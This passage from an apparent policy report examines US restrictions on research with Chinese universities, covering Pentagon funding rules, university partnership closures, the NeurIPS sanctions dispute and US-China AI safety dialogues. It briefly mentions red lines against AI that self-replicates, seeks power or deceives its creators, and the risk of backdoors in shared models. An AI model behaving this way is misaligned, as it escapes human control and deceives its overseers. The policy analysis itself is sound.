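The Section 1286 list may soon grow. In October 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, asked the Pentagon to add 58 universities, 62 laboratories and 14 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Tsinghua is among the 58, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools* (2026). One ground for adding a university is that SASTIND jointly administers or supports it, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions*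 (2026).

Zhejiang University would qualify because it has had a SASTIND agreement since 2016, but AsiaOne doesn't name it. Such an agreement is weak evidence by itself. Tsinghua's missile laboratory and military AI project would be much stronger reasons to list that university.

Moolenaar also wants to bar anyone with support from the China Scholarship Council from Pentagon-funded research. The council pays for many Chinese students abroad, and the ban would apply to them whether or not their university is listed.

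### One paper, three possible coauthors

Suppose an American professor has a Pentagon grant for fundamental research on adversarial robustness. She wants to write a paper with a Chinese professor on training image classifiers to resist attack. They plan to publish the paper and its code, and neither will send the other equipment.

If a researcher's grant proposal includes joint work with a coauthor at Shanghai Jiao Tong, the Pentagon will not fund that work without a waiver. The researcher also can't run the grant's experiments on the university's computers. The rules are less clear for a partnership that begins halfway through a grant, because the matrix defines a banned collaboration as research identified in the proposal. The safe course is to keep the partnership off the grant, because the Pentagon's general policy forbids using its funds for such work.

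She could still write the paper with other funding. The matrix states explicitly that coauthorship alone is not a reason to reject her next Pentagon proposal. But for five years after the paper appears, reviewers must require steps to reduce the risk ("mitigation"), which they choose case by case. The Pentagon also warns that working with anyone affiliated with a listed institution may hurt a researcher's eligibility for federal funding. Many professors will reasonably conclude that such a paper isn't worth the risk to their funding.

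The five-year rule covers work that raised no objection at the time, because reviewers check whether a coauthor's institution is on a list when they review the proposal, not when the paper was published. A paper that one researcher wrote with a coauthor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2023 became a problem in July 2026. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the attention to coauthors is a real challenge for universities, since some international authors contribute very little to a paper.

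The matrix's definition of "affiliation" excludes undergraduate and graduate students, so a paper whose only Shanghai author is a doctoral student arguably wouldn't trigger the five-year rule. This gap is small because the student's supervisor is usually an author too.

The Section 1286 ban doesn't apply if a Tsinghua coauthor works in, say, the computer science department. Tsinghua's entry names only CISS, whereas the entry for the Chinese Academy of Sciences names both the parent body and some of its institutes, so the natural reading is that the ban doesn't cover the rest of Tsinghua. The proposal can include joint research with her, and the grant can pay for her share of it.

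A researcher subject to the Pentagon's policy who writes with a Tsinghua coauthor must also check the coauthor's other posts. A second job at Zhipu, an AI company with roots at Tsinghua, would trigger the ban, because Zhipu is on the Entity List and the policy covers employees of listed companies. The Pentagon also lists the Changjiang Scholar professorship and the Thousand Talents Plan, titles that senior Chinese scientists often hold, as recruitment programs that threaten national security. A coauthor in one of these programs triggers mitigation if the program meets the legal definition of "malign". If the Tsinghua side pays for the researcher's travel or student, that is Chinese funding, which also requires mitigation.

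If the Pentagon grants Moolenaar's request, reviewers will treat Tsinghua as they now treat Shanghai Jiao Tong, including for papers already published.

The ban doesn't apply to a coauthor who works only at Zhejiang University, because no part of the university is on the Section 1286 list. The checks on second jobs, talent programs and funding are the same as at Tsinghua. Huawei is the main company to check for, because it worked with the university on the safer version of DeepSeek's model. If Huawei joined the robustness project, the Pentagon couldn't fund it, because Huawei is on the Entity List. A third author from Hangzhou Dianzi University, in the same city, would also make the project ineligible.

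In all three cases, the paper would contain the same mathematics and the PLA could read it, so the ban does little to protect the published method. It can keep Pentagon money out of a partnership that also passes on unpublished results and practical skill. These benefits depend on who the partner is, and the list of universities is only a rough guide to that.

### What Congress has rejected and may still pass

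Moolenaar proposed a much broader ban in his SAFE Research Act, which would have covered every federal research agency. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) barred awards to scientists if they or their research collaborators had an affiliation with a "hostile foreign entity" when they applied or in the previous five years. Scientists could avoid the five-year rule by ending the affiliation within 90 days of the law taking effect.

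The House added the act to its defense bill for fiscal year 2026. The AIP, a federation of physics societies, reported that the act would have let agency heads grant exceptions case by case. University associations objected in a letter published by the AAU, which represents leading research universities. They pointed out that scientists would have to disclose gifts of any value, conference attendance, teaching mentorships and personal travel, and said it was unclear how the government would use this information. More than 750 scholars signed a separate letter, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025).

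Negotiators dropped the act in December 2025. They also removed a House provision that would have barred lead scientists on defense projects from working with certain foreign entities for three years, the AIP reported. They extended the Section 1286 funding ban, but for only one year. AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* describes the ban as a continuation of one in the previous year's bill.

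Fiscal year 2026 ended on September 30, but the one-year ban still applies to money Congress provided for that year, and the Pentagon can normally commit research funds over two years. Congress would have to renew the ban for it to cover new money. The Pentagon's own policy has no expiration date, so a lapse in the law would not by itself allow Pentagon-funded work with Shanghai Jiao Tong.

A renewal would be part of the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

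The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a draft from June, proposes a broader ban. It would forbid using any federal research award to collaborate with an institution on any of a long series of government lists, or with a person associated with such an institution. Collaboration would include coauthorship, shared data and joint supervision of students. The draft names no sponsor, and a proposed amendment does not show what the final law will contain.

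Under that draft, the professor in the example could not avoid the ban by moving her Shanghai Jiao Tong paper to a National Science Foundation grant. She could still download and test the public code for Tsinghua's momentum attack, because the draft exempts material open to everyone. It also exempts papers with at least 25 authors or ten institutions. That would cover papers from large physics experiments but few papers on adversarial examples, which usually have a handful of authors.

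### The dispute over NeurIPS

In March 2026 the restrictions extended beyond grants to publishing. NeurIPS, the conference that hosted the 2017 attack-and-defense competition, announced that it would not accept papers from institutions under American sanctions. The foundation that runs the conference is in California and has to obey American law.

News reports disagreed about how far the rule went. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) said it banned organizations on the Specially Designated Nationals list, the Treasury Department's main sanctions list. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among the companies affected, but those two are on the Entity List and a Treasury list that restricts investment, not the main sanctions list. Both reports can be right only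 if the rule as first published reached further than the main list. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reported that researchers also couldn't tell whether the rule stopped people at sanctioned institutions from reviewing and editing papers.

Senior researchers in China quickly resigned from conference roles, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to stay away unless NeurIPS changed the rule. On March 27 the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, announced a boycott. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reported that the association accused the organizers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges".

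The organizers apologized the same day. They blamed a misunderstanding between the NeurIPS foundation and its lawyers, and said they had never meant to restrict anyone beyond what the law required. They corrected the policy and described it as consistent with those of ACM and IEEE, the two big professional societies in computing and electronics. IEEE had made a similar mistake in 2019 when it stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers, a decision it reversed within days.

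The NeurIPS rule was never obviously aimed at Tsinghua, Zhejiang University or Shanghai Jiao Tong. The Section 1286 list restricts Pentagon funding and does not require conferences to reject papers, so Shanghai Jiao Tong's scientists can still submit. But an organizer might exclude them by confusing one government list with another, or by banning more people than necessary out of caution.

Conferences and journals have a lot to lose from such mistakes. Authors based in China accounted for 40 percent of the 40,000 articles that ACM published in 2025, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS organizing committee, concluded that Chinese researchers can't always depend on rules that others write. If many of them agree and publish elsewhere, foreign scientists will find it harder to follow Chinese work on AI security, including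 work that worries their own governments.

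## What happened to joint institutes and joint papers

American universities began closing their joint institutes in China under pressure from Congress, two years before the Pentagon ordered its reviews. In September 2024 the Republican majorities of two House committees, the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and the education committee, published *CCP on the Quad*, a report on American research that they believed had helped China's armed forces. They had found more than 8,800 papers with US government funding and coauthors in China, thousands of them tied to China's defense industry, according to the Select Committee's follow-up report, *Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties* (2025).

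The 2024 report also examined three joint institutes, which are schools or research centers in China that an American and a Chinese university run together. Berkeley had one with Tsinghua, Georgia Tech with Tianjin University, and Pittsburgh with Sichuan University. Kharon quotes the report as calling such partnerships "sophisticated conduits" for American technology and expertise. Within a year the select committee counted all three as closed, along with Michigan's institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong.

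### Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Michigan

The Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute was a research center that also taught graduate students. By 2018 it had secured more than $220 million from the Shenzhen city government. The House investigators objected that its conferences on sensitive technologies brought in organizations linked to the PLA, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *'Lack of Legal Guardrails'*. The conferences are weak evidence of technology transfer unless someone knows what the speakers presented. Berkeley disputed many of the report's findings, according to The San Juan Daily Star, but it told lawmakers soon after the report came out that it had started giving up its ownership of the institute.

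Berkeley lost a research base that a Chinese city largely funded. There is no known public list of the projects that stopped. But individual contact with Tsinghua continued, and the 2026 paper on adversarial clothing had a Berkeley coauthor.

Georgia Tech's institute, also in Shenzhen, received more than $8.5 million in startup funding, of which Georgia Tech paid $28,000. The university announced its exit on September 6, 2024, shortly before the House report came out. Daily Excelsior's *US-China research has given Beijing's military technology boost, House GOP says* quotes the university's explanation that the partnership was "no longer tenable" after the Commerce Department accused Tianjin University of stealing trade secrets. But that accusation dates from 2020, and Georgia Tech stayed for four more years. The select committee's investigation, which opened in the summer of 2024, probably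 explains the timing better.

Georgia Tech called the report's claims unsubstantiated and said the institute did no research, transferred no technology and sent no federal money to China. If that is true, students lost a way to earn an American engineering degree in Shenzhen, but no research ended. The select committee argues that teaching engineering on a large scale is itself a security risk because it gives China lasting access to American expertise. The same argument would apply to Chinese students taking those courses in Atlanta.

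Michigan had worked with Shanghai Jiao Tong for two decades, and their institute had 35 laboratories in computing, mechanical engineering and materials. Santa Ono, then Michigan's president, announced the end of the partnership in January 2025, after John Moolenaar, the select committee's chairman, asked him to end it. Ono said international partnerships had "deeply enriched" the university's teaching, according to AsAmNews' *University of Michigan ends partnership with Chinese university* (2025). He also said he took national security very seriously and promised better vetting of international students' visa requirements (iNFOnews' *University of Michigan to end partnership with a Chinese university*).

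Of the three Chinese partners, Shanghai Jiao Tong has the best-documented military work on AI. The committee's evidence about the institute itself is more mixed. It includes a faculty visit to the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which develops missiles, and that is a fair reason for concern. The committee also cites military drills for first-year students, but these are not a reason for concern because Chinese universities routinely require them.

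In October 2024, prosecutors charged five students with misleading investigators about a nighttime visit to Camp Grayling, a military training site in Michigan, and with deleting photographs, but not with spying. The committee's follow-up also says, incorrectly, that prosecutors charged them with using drones to watch the site. The visit justified questions about the students, but it has no obvious connection to the institute's teaching or research.

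### The Illinois institute that stayed open

The select committee opened inquiries into nine joint institutes and reported in September 2025 that eight had shut down. One of the eight was the Zhejiang University–University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign Institute (ZJUI), an engineering college in Haining, near Hangzhou. In October, the committee's list of ended partnerships, *Universities Step Up, End China Ties* (2025), still named Zhejiang University as a "former" partner of Illinois.

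The institute was operating at the time. Illinois's provost attended the ceremony for new students on September 14, 2025, according to the ZJU-UIUC Institute. ZJUI's *Newsletter Vol33* (2026) reports that Illinois's chancellor, Charles Isbell, spoke at the graduation on May 31, 2026, where students received Illinois degrees. The newsletter also names prizewinning students due to graduate in 2029.

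As of mid-2026, the institute was open, although a congressional committee had listed it as closed. Illinois may have told the committee that it would wind the institute down, which would allow current students to finish, but no public statement to that effect is known. A university that is closing a program normally stops admissions first, so whether the institute admitted a new class in September 2026 would be a good test of whether it was winding down.

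ZJUI also does research, and had six papers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026. Its dean, Wu Yingcai, is probably the large-model safety researcher of that name. In March 2026 ZJUI started a provincial project on automated landing sites for delivery drones. One partner is a Hangzhou institute of Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons. The stated purpose is civilian, and the newsletter doesn't mention any Illinois professor in the project. Still, an American university should know when an institute that bears its name takes on a Seven Sons partner for drone research.

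### The partnerships that remain

In September 2025 the committee named 13 other institutes from its earlier report that still appeared to be running, including Duke's with Wuhan University and New York University's with East China Normal University. In October it listed more universities that had left their partnerships, including Miami and Arizona, and complained that NYU Shanghai had "failed to act" (Washington Square News (2025)). The committee bases its case against East China Normal on a spectroscopy laboratory that works with a defense laboratory and with CASC, which makes missiles and spacecraft. East China Normal's military AI contracts are more relevant to AI concerns than the spectroscopy, but neither shows that NYU Shanghai's own staff did military work.

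The Pentagon's 2026 reviews went beyond joint institutes. The 30 universities had about two weeks to end any problematic partnerships. About 80 "termination-related actions" followed, including precautionary ones against institutions not on the Section 1286 list, according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). The total therefore overstates how many ties to listed institutions ended, and an "action" could be anything from closing a degree program to dropping an inactive agreement.

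Virginia Tech's program with Xidian University is one of the few cases for which details are available. In 2025, Virginia Tech decided to close the joint undergraduate program and stopped admitting students, but planned to let enrolled students continue until 2029. It now says the program will end after the current academic year, two years early, according to IANS's *US university fast-tracks closure of joint programme with Chinese institution* (2026). The university had already been briefing its teachers on research security before and after their trips to Xidian. The earlier closure mostly hurts the remaining students, and it is hard to see what two more years of undergraduate teaching would have given the PLA.

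### Joint papers with defense laboratories

Joint institutes are easy to find because they have names and campuses. Much more collaboration takes place between individual scientists, and the usual evidence of it is a joint paper. In a February 2026 study for the Center for Research Security and Integrity, Stoff and colleagues looked for papers that researchers at American institutions had written with researchers at China's officially designated defense laboratories.

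One study started with more than 200 known or suspected defense laboratories, collected their English and Chinese names, and searched a publications database for papers from January 2019 through July 2025. It excluded papers with more than 15 authors, because their American and Chinese contributors may never have dealt with each other. It then checked each laboratory's status, which left 1,793 papers involving 45 laboratories. Of those papers, 313 credited US federal funding.

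The result depends somewhat on what counts as a defense laboratory. The most frequent partner, Central South University's powder metallurgy laboratory, has a less certain defense status than the others. Excluding it would reduce the total to about 1,500 papers, and the number acknowledging federal funding to about 230.

The study's figure of $943.5 million is the full value of the federal grants credited in the 313 papers. Much less than that went to the joint work. For example, if a research center's scientists credit a $20 million grant in 400 papers, and one of those papers has a coauthor at a Chinese defense laboratory, the study's method counts the whole $20 million. An equal share for that one paper would be $50,000.

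This matters because almost 72 percent of the total came from the National Science Foundation, and many of its grants were large awards for centers and shared computing facilities. Stoff and colleagues recognized the problem in other cases, excluding $247 billion in Energy Department contracts for running laboratories because including them would be misleading, and an Air Force fellowship program worth almost $70 million because only one paper had cited it. Applying the same reasoning to the foundation's grants would remove part of that money from the total.

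The researchers say their figure is too low because some papers don't disclose their funding and the value of some grants isn't public. The figure does omit grants, but nobody can work out from acknowledgements how much was spent on joint research, so adding the full value of more grants would not bring it closer to that amount. The count of 313 papers is a more reliable measure of joint research.

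Stoff and colleagues had expected joint papers to become rarer, because federal agencies had been warning universities about research security since about 2019. They found only a modest drop in 2024, and papers in the first seven months of 2025 were on pace to match 2024. Research often takes years to publish, though, so some of these papers reflect decisions from 2021 or 2022. The data are good evidence that the earlier warnings had little effect, but they end before the Pentagon's stricter 2026 policy and its reviews, so they can't show whether the new rules work.

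### How much of this concerns AI

The study sorts its papers by laboratory, funding agency and American institution, so it doesn't include a count of AI papers, though the most frequent partners give some indication.

| Laboratory | Parent institution | Papers with US authors | Crediting US federal funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powder metallurgy | Central South University | 285 | 80 |
| Solidification processing | Northwestern Polytechnical University | 213 | 49 |
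| Advanced welding and joining | Harbin Institute of Technology | 102 | 25 |
| Computational physics | China Academy of Engineering Physics | 62 | 22 |

The first three laboratories do materials research and together account for a third of all the papers. The fourth belongs to China's nuclear weapons complex. Some of the other 41 laboratories may do a great deal of AI research, so the share for the whole collection is unknown.

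AI appears in the study's examples mostly as a tool for other sciences. In one paper, researchers from Princeton, Berkeley, Peking University and the nuclear weapons complex used AI to simulate large, complex materials. The U.S. Navy and Energy Department helped fund the American side. One Chinese coauthor also studies how metals behave under shock, which is useful for designing explosives. The overlap with weapons research is serious, but the work is unrelated to fooling or defending classifiers.

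Research on AI security could also continue for years without appearing in this count. A paper qualifies only if an author lists a designated defense laboratory, and Zhejiang University's best-known AI security researchers have no known post in one. The adversarial clothing paper appeared after the study's cutoff. A more useful count would cover papers on AI safety and adversarial robustness since 2023 with authors in both countries, and sort them by the Chinese author's laboratory and funding. The slow decline in materials papers is no reason to think that joint AI security research has held steady.

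A reviewer who only counts joint papers can miss a working partnership that questions about visits and shared students would reveal. This lesson from the study probably carries over to AI security. A single professor at the University of Tennessee was an author of 54 of the papers. That relationship grew alongside years of exchanges in which Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the university's partner, sent more than 30 materials researchers to work at Central South University. People who work side by side learn things that never reach a paper, such as which experiments failed and why. In AI security, a visitor may learn about an attack months before anyone publishes it.

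### How wide a ban should be

Stoff and colleagues conclude that voluntary caution has failed and that some partnerships should be off limits by default. Their best evidence is that the universities seem to have done little checking, even of public information. Many of the 45 laboratories were in ASPI's public tracker, yet joint papers continued to appear. The science foundation pays a group of 11 universities to lead American efforts on research security, and researchers at six of them had each written at least ten papers with defense laboratories. One paper on ceramics with a Pennsylvania State University coauthor lists an office of the PLA Air Force among its authors' affiliations.

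A default ban also spares scientists from guessing how a partner will use the results. A main purpose of a designated defense laboratory is to develop military applications, even when a project is about batteries or car radar. The American coauthor can't supervise what the laboratory later does with the results.

One argument against wide bans is that they would cut off useful research contact. Even the US Department of Defense, in the decision matrix that enforces its own restrictions, calls international collaboration important for progress in fundamental research. In AI security, *TextBugger* and Tsinghua's winning entries in Google's 2017 competition both came out of open contact with Americans. Without that contact, Americans would probably have learned of both results later and had less chance to question the people who produced them.

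University leaders also object to how the government has applied its rules. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents college presidents, said the Pentagon's order implied wrongdoing without evidence. Her council had helped develop the first version of the Section 1286 list, and most of its members had since moved away from research with the listed institutions, according to Hollingsworth (2026), in *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*. She worried that universities would be held liable for partnerships older than the list. Her account of the members' behavior is hard to reconcile with the study's flat trend, although the two cover different sets of Chinese institutions.

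Much of the disagreement is about which institutions a ban would cover. In an earlier count, Stoff found about 27,000 papers that American institutions had written since 2019 with Chinese institutions that belong to the military or support defense research. The number of papers written with designated laboratories is about one-fifteenth of that. Strong evidence supports a ban on the designated laboratories, and as far as the public record shows, it would have almost no effect on AI security research. Banning work with every university that has a defense agreement would stop far more research, including all joint papers with Tsinghua and Zhejiang University, and the study of 45 laboratories doesn't provide the evidence for a ban that broad.

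However, the narrow ban has a gap. Tsinghua's 100-million-yuan project went to a team of AI researchers, and the public account of it doesn't mention a designated defense laboratory. A rule based only on official labels would have let an American join that team. Requiring Chinese coauthors to disclose their current military funding would address this more directly than banning their universities, but it depends on honest answers, which secrecy rules may forbid.

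The rules were narrow, but some of the 30 universities cut ties that the list didn't require them to cut, partly because they risked losing federal funding if they kept a bad partnership and faced no penalty for ending a harmless one. The Pentagon then publicly praised seven of the universities for going beyond minimum compliance.

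## AI safety dialogues and technical cooperation with Chinese researchers

While American universities were closing joint institutes in China, senior AI scientists from Tsinghua and other Chinese civilian universities kept meeting foreign colleagues to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. These meetings produce public statements and research agendas, which carry less risk than joint experiments, and most of the Chinese scientists who attend do not study adversarial examples.

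### Who meets whom

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading scientists from China and the West. IDAIS lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Andrew Yao, dean of Tsinghua's College of AI, signed the first three statements, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a list of signatories from the research group FAR.AI. Dong Yinpeng teaches at the college, but Yao's signature doesn't commit his staff. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, signed in Beijing and Venice and met Yao again in Shanghai.

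In Beijing the scientists wanted to prohibit AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators. The Venice statement, printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, called for incident reporting and contingency plans. It also asked developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross red lines like those proposed in Beijing.

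Singapore hosts a larger meeting. The first, in April 2025, drew more than 100 participants from 11 countries and led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The second, in May 2026, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute contributed, along with people from these Chinese institutions:

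| Institution | Steering committee | Other contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin | Xu Wei |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Andrew Yao | None |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Zhou Bowen | Xu Jia, Shao Jing, Meng Ling Yu, Hu Xia |
| Fudan University and Shanghai Innovation Institute | None | Pan Xudong |
| Zhejiang University | None | Du Yuejin |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | None | Liu Bo, Hu Naying |
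| RealAI | None | Tian Tian |
| Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei | None | Liu Dapeng, Yang Xiaofang, Sunny Yuqing Sun, Xiao Yajun |

These people are contributors, not signatories. The organizers sent drafts to everyone at the conference and tried to record points of broad agreement, so those listed took part but do not necessarily endorse every sentence.

Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and Dong Yinpeng are not on the list, and neither are Zhejiang University's Xu Wenyuan, Ren Kui and Ji Shouling. The nearest link to Tsinghua's 100-million-yuan defense project is Tian Tian, the chief executive of RealAI, where Zhang Bo, whose team took on the project, was chief scientist. This doesn't show that Tian had any part in the project. The Pentagon added Fudan to its Section 1286 list two months after the meeting. American scientists can still meet with Pan Xudong, but they can't spend Pentagon research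 money on a joint project with him.

China also has a nominee on the panel that advises Yoshua Bengio, chair of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated its members. The panel gives technical feedback and doesn't endorse any policy.

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a line for communicating about AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange was due in November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement. Days earlier, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) had described mistrust and accusations of AI theft as obstacles.

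*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials support such talks because they give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably learns similar things about the United States.

Unofficial talks have lasted longer than official ones. *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) draws on R. David Edelman's seven years in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security. Brookings, a Washington think tank, has held such a dialogue since 2019 with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, and it covers the risks of military AI. The center is the only part of Tsinghua on the Section 1286 list, so the Pentagon has barred the use of its research money for joint work with the center.

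### Sorting topics by risk

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) argues that the danger of joint research depends heavily on the topic. American and Chinese researchers already do plenty of AI safety research together. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and has kept that position, although most American papers in the field have no foreign coauthor.

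Rivals have cooperated on far more dangerous technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries wanted fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

Existing checks on research partnerships mostly look at who the partner is. Bucknall and colleagues add four questions about the work itself:

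- Could it advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere? Some safety methods also make models more useful. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers is one example.
- Could it help a rival catch up or pull ahead?
- Could it expose secrets about something other than AI? A study of AI-assisted cyberattacks might require details of a country's power grid.
- Could a partner use it to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software?

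They apply these questions to four areas and find two of them easier than the rest. One is verification, which means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Checking a claim doesn't improve the system, and the parties can agree to check only facts they already share. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries photograph each other's territory from the air with sensors of an agreed resolution.

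Verification still has risks. An inspector in a data center might learn how its security works, and a country that helps design the verification tool could build in a flaw to hide its own cheating. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

Protocols, meaning shared written procedures and definitions, are the other easier area. They mostly record what everyone already knows, so nobody has to reveal much. The main danger is political, since states and companies sometimes bend international standards to their own advantage. One suggested topic is a common definition of an AI incident, which the new line of communication between Washington and Beijing will need. Without a shared definition, one side might report every serious chatbot failure while the other reports nothing.

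Bucknall and colleagues consider cooperation on shared infrastructure and evaluations harder, because computers that run safety experiments can also train other models, and some evaluations need sensitive information or close access to a model. They don't rule out cooperation in either area and see little risk in some parts of both, such as common software for running tests.

Their ratings are expert judgments, and they don't claim that their list of risks is complete. They also leave out the benefits of each topic and say little about differences between partners, which matter because cooperating on even a low-risk topic can be a bad idea if the partner is a missile laboratory.

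### What the test means for AI security

The same questions apply to adversarial robustness, although it is not one of the four areas. The table shows how they apply to robustness and three neighboring topics.

| Topic | General AI progress | Advantage to a rival | Exposure of other secrets | Chance of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Dependable models are easier to put to use | Mainly through unpublished know-how | Low with public data, high with military sensors | Backdoors in shared models |
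| Red-teaming | Small | High if the attacks still work | High for cyber and weapons tests | High if it needs access to private models |
| Evaluation methods | Small, though developers may train for the test | Techniques that draw out a model's best performance | Depends on the subject | Low for public benchmarks |
| Verification | Small | Small if limited to facts all parties know | Inspectors may see hardware and security | Flaws in the checking tool |

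Robustness research is the most difficult case. Bucknall and colleagues warn that safety research can make a system more suitable for deployment, and Chinese defense writers have cited unreliability as a reason to hold back military AI. But the risk varies widely within the field. Work on making a chatbot resist manipulation gives an army little help with weapons, while work on recognizing camouflaged vehicles from the air could help directly. A sensible limit would therefore depend on the application.

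Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. An attack is most useful to a hostile user before the developer has fixed the problem. Two groups can avoid much of this danger if each attacks only its own models or public ones and shares an attack only after the affected developers have had time to respond.

Sharing evaluation methods can help a rival improve its models if the methods are designed to find the most a model can do. For example, developers discovered that telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Testers use this instruction to measure a model's full capabilities, and some developers later built it into their products. Public benchmarks for false, biased or harmful answers, such as Tsinghua's MultiTrust, carry much less risk.

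Verification may be where researchers who study attacks have the most to offer. Bucknall and colleagues include watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated pictures, in this area. Someone who knows how to fool an image classifier with small changes has a good chance of removing a watermark the same way. Both governments would benefit from learning about that weakness early, and the work requires no military data.

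### The argument against cooperation

The case against working with AI safety researchers at defense-linked universities requires three claims to be true. There must be a real chance that the researcher will help the PLA, the cooperation must provide something that isn't already public, and the resulting harm must outweigh the benefits of the joint work. Some critics would add that taking defense money is disqualifying in itself.

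A university's defense agreements make military ties more likely among its staff. But at Tsinghua, the best evidence of such ties concerns Zhang Bo's team, and no known public record connects that team's project to the Tsinghua scientists on the Singapore steering committee. Critics can answer that secrecy would hide such a connection, and that China's 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens to assist the intelligence services. But that law applies equally to scientists at universities with no defense work. If it is a sufficient reason to avoid collaboration, it is a reason to avoid it with anyone in China, not only with scientists at defense-linked universities.

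People usually answer the claim about new knowledge by saying that the work is already public. This is convincing for dialogues, which mainly produce published texts, and for papers that come with code, but much less so for a year-long visit or a shared folder of unpublished attacks.

Supporters of cooperation also say that safer AI benefits both sides. Casper and colleagues compare AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share information about aviation safety. The comparison works well for accidents and criminal misuse that could spread across borders, since neither government gains if, for example, a stolen model helps someone make a biological weapon.

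The comparison with the permissive action link works less well for AI used in weapons. The link could only stop a weapon from going off, while a robust image recognizer also helps a weapon find its target. An American government could reasonably want Chinese weapons to have reliable safeguards against accidental use and still refuse to help improve their targeting.

The complaint about taking defense money also applies to American researchers. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a program that paid for research on defenses against adversarial examples, including patterns placed on physical objects. The teams included Intel, Georgia Tech, IBM and the University of Chicago, and they released some of their tools to the public, including IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. If Tsinghua's website is right that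 IBM's test platform includes the momentum attack, which was invented at Tsinghua, then researchers with DARPA money have been improving a toolbox that contains it.

GARD shows that military funding is compatible with open and useful research on robustness. A foreign scientist who refuses to work with anyone who takes defense money would also have to avoid some leading American groups. But most American critics object specifically to helping the PLA, and the example of GARD doesn't address that objection. A Chinese official could similarly object to GARD because it helps the US military.

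Outsiders also know more about the American project than the Chinese one. DARPA publicly described GARD's aims, while the main public evidence for the Tsinghua project is a few lines in You Zheng's article. American researchers can fairly ask a Chinese partner for the same openness, provided they disclose any DARPA money they receive.

Military-civil fusion is a strong reason not to share unpublished methods, especially those for recognizing targets, with a team that has a military sponsor, but a weak reason to avoid public dialogues, joint standards and research on verification, whichever university the Chinese participants come from.

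### Secrecy and travel rules in China

Chinese rules also limit cooperation, and they apply most strictly to researchers with classified duties. China revised its State Secrets Law in February 2024, effective that May, according to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024). The Chinese text of the revised law, available in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), divides people in classified posts into core, important and general personnel. Employers must vet them, and they must complete secrecy training and sign a pledge.

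Anyone in such a post needs official approval to leave the country. The authorities must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. People who leave the post go through a "declassification period" (脱密期), which limits the jobs they can take and their travel abroad. The 2010 law already required approval for travel and restricted later jobs. The revision added travel to the restrictions during the declassification period and provided for compensation or other treatment for people whose rights suffer because of secrecy.

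The duty to keep secrets continues after that period. Unless other rules apply, secrets at the lowest level stay classified for up to 10 years, those at the middle level for up to 20 and those at the highest for up to 30. Officials can extend these terms. A student who worked on a lowest-level secret from 2018 might therefore be unable to discuss it with a foreign colleague until 2028. China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024) reports that rules in force since September 2024 specify in more detail how employers must manage people before, during and after they hold a classified post.

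The law also forbids people to mention state secrets in private conversations and letters, and requires institutions to check information for secrets before publishing it. WilmerHale also discusses "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could do some harm if it leaked. This category is vague enough to make a cautious university administrator withhold a lot of information.

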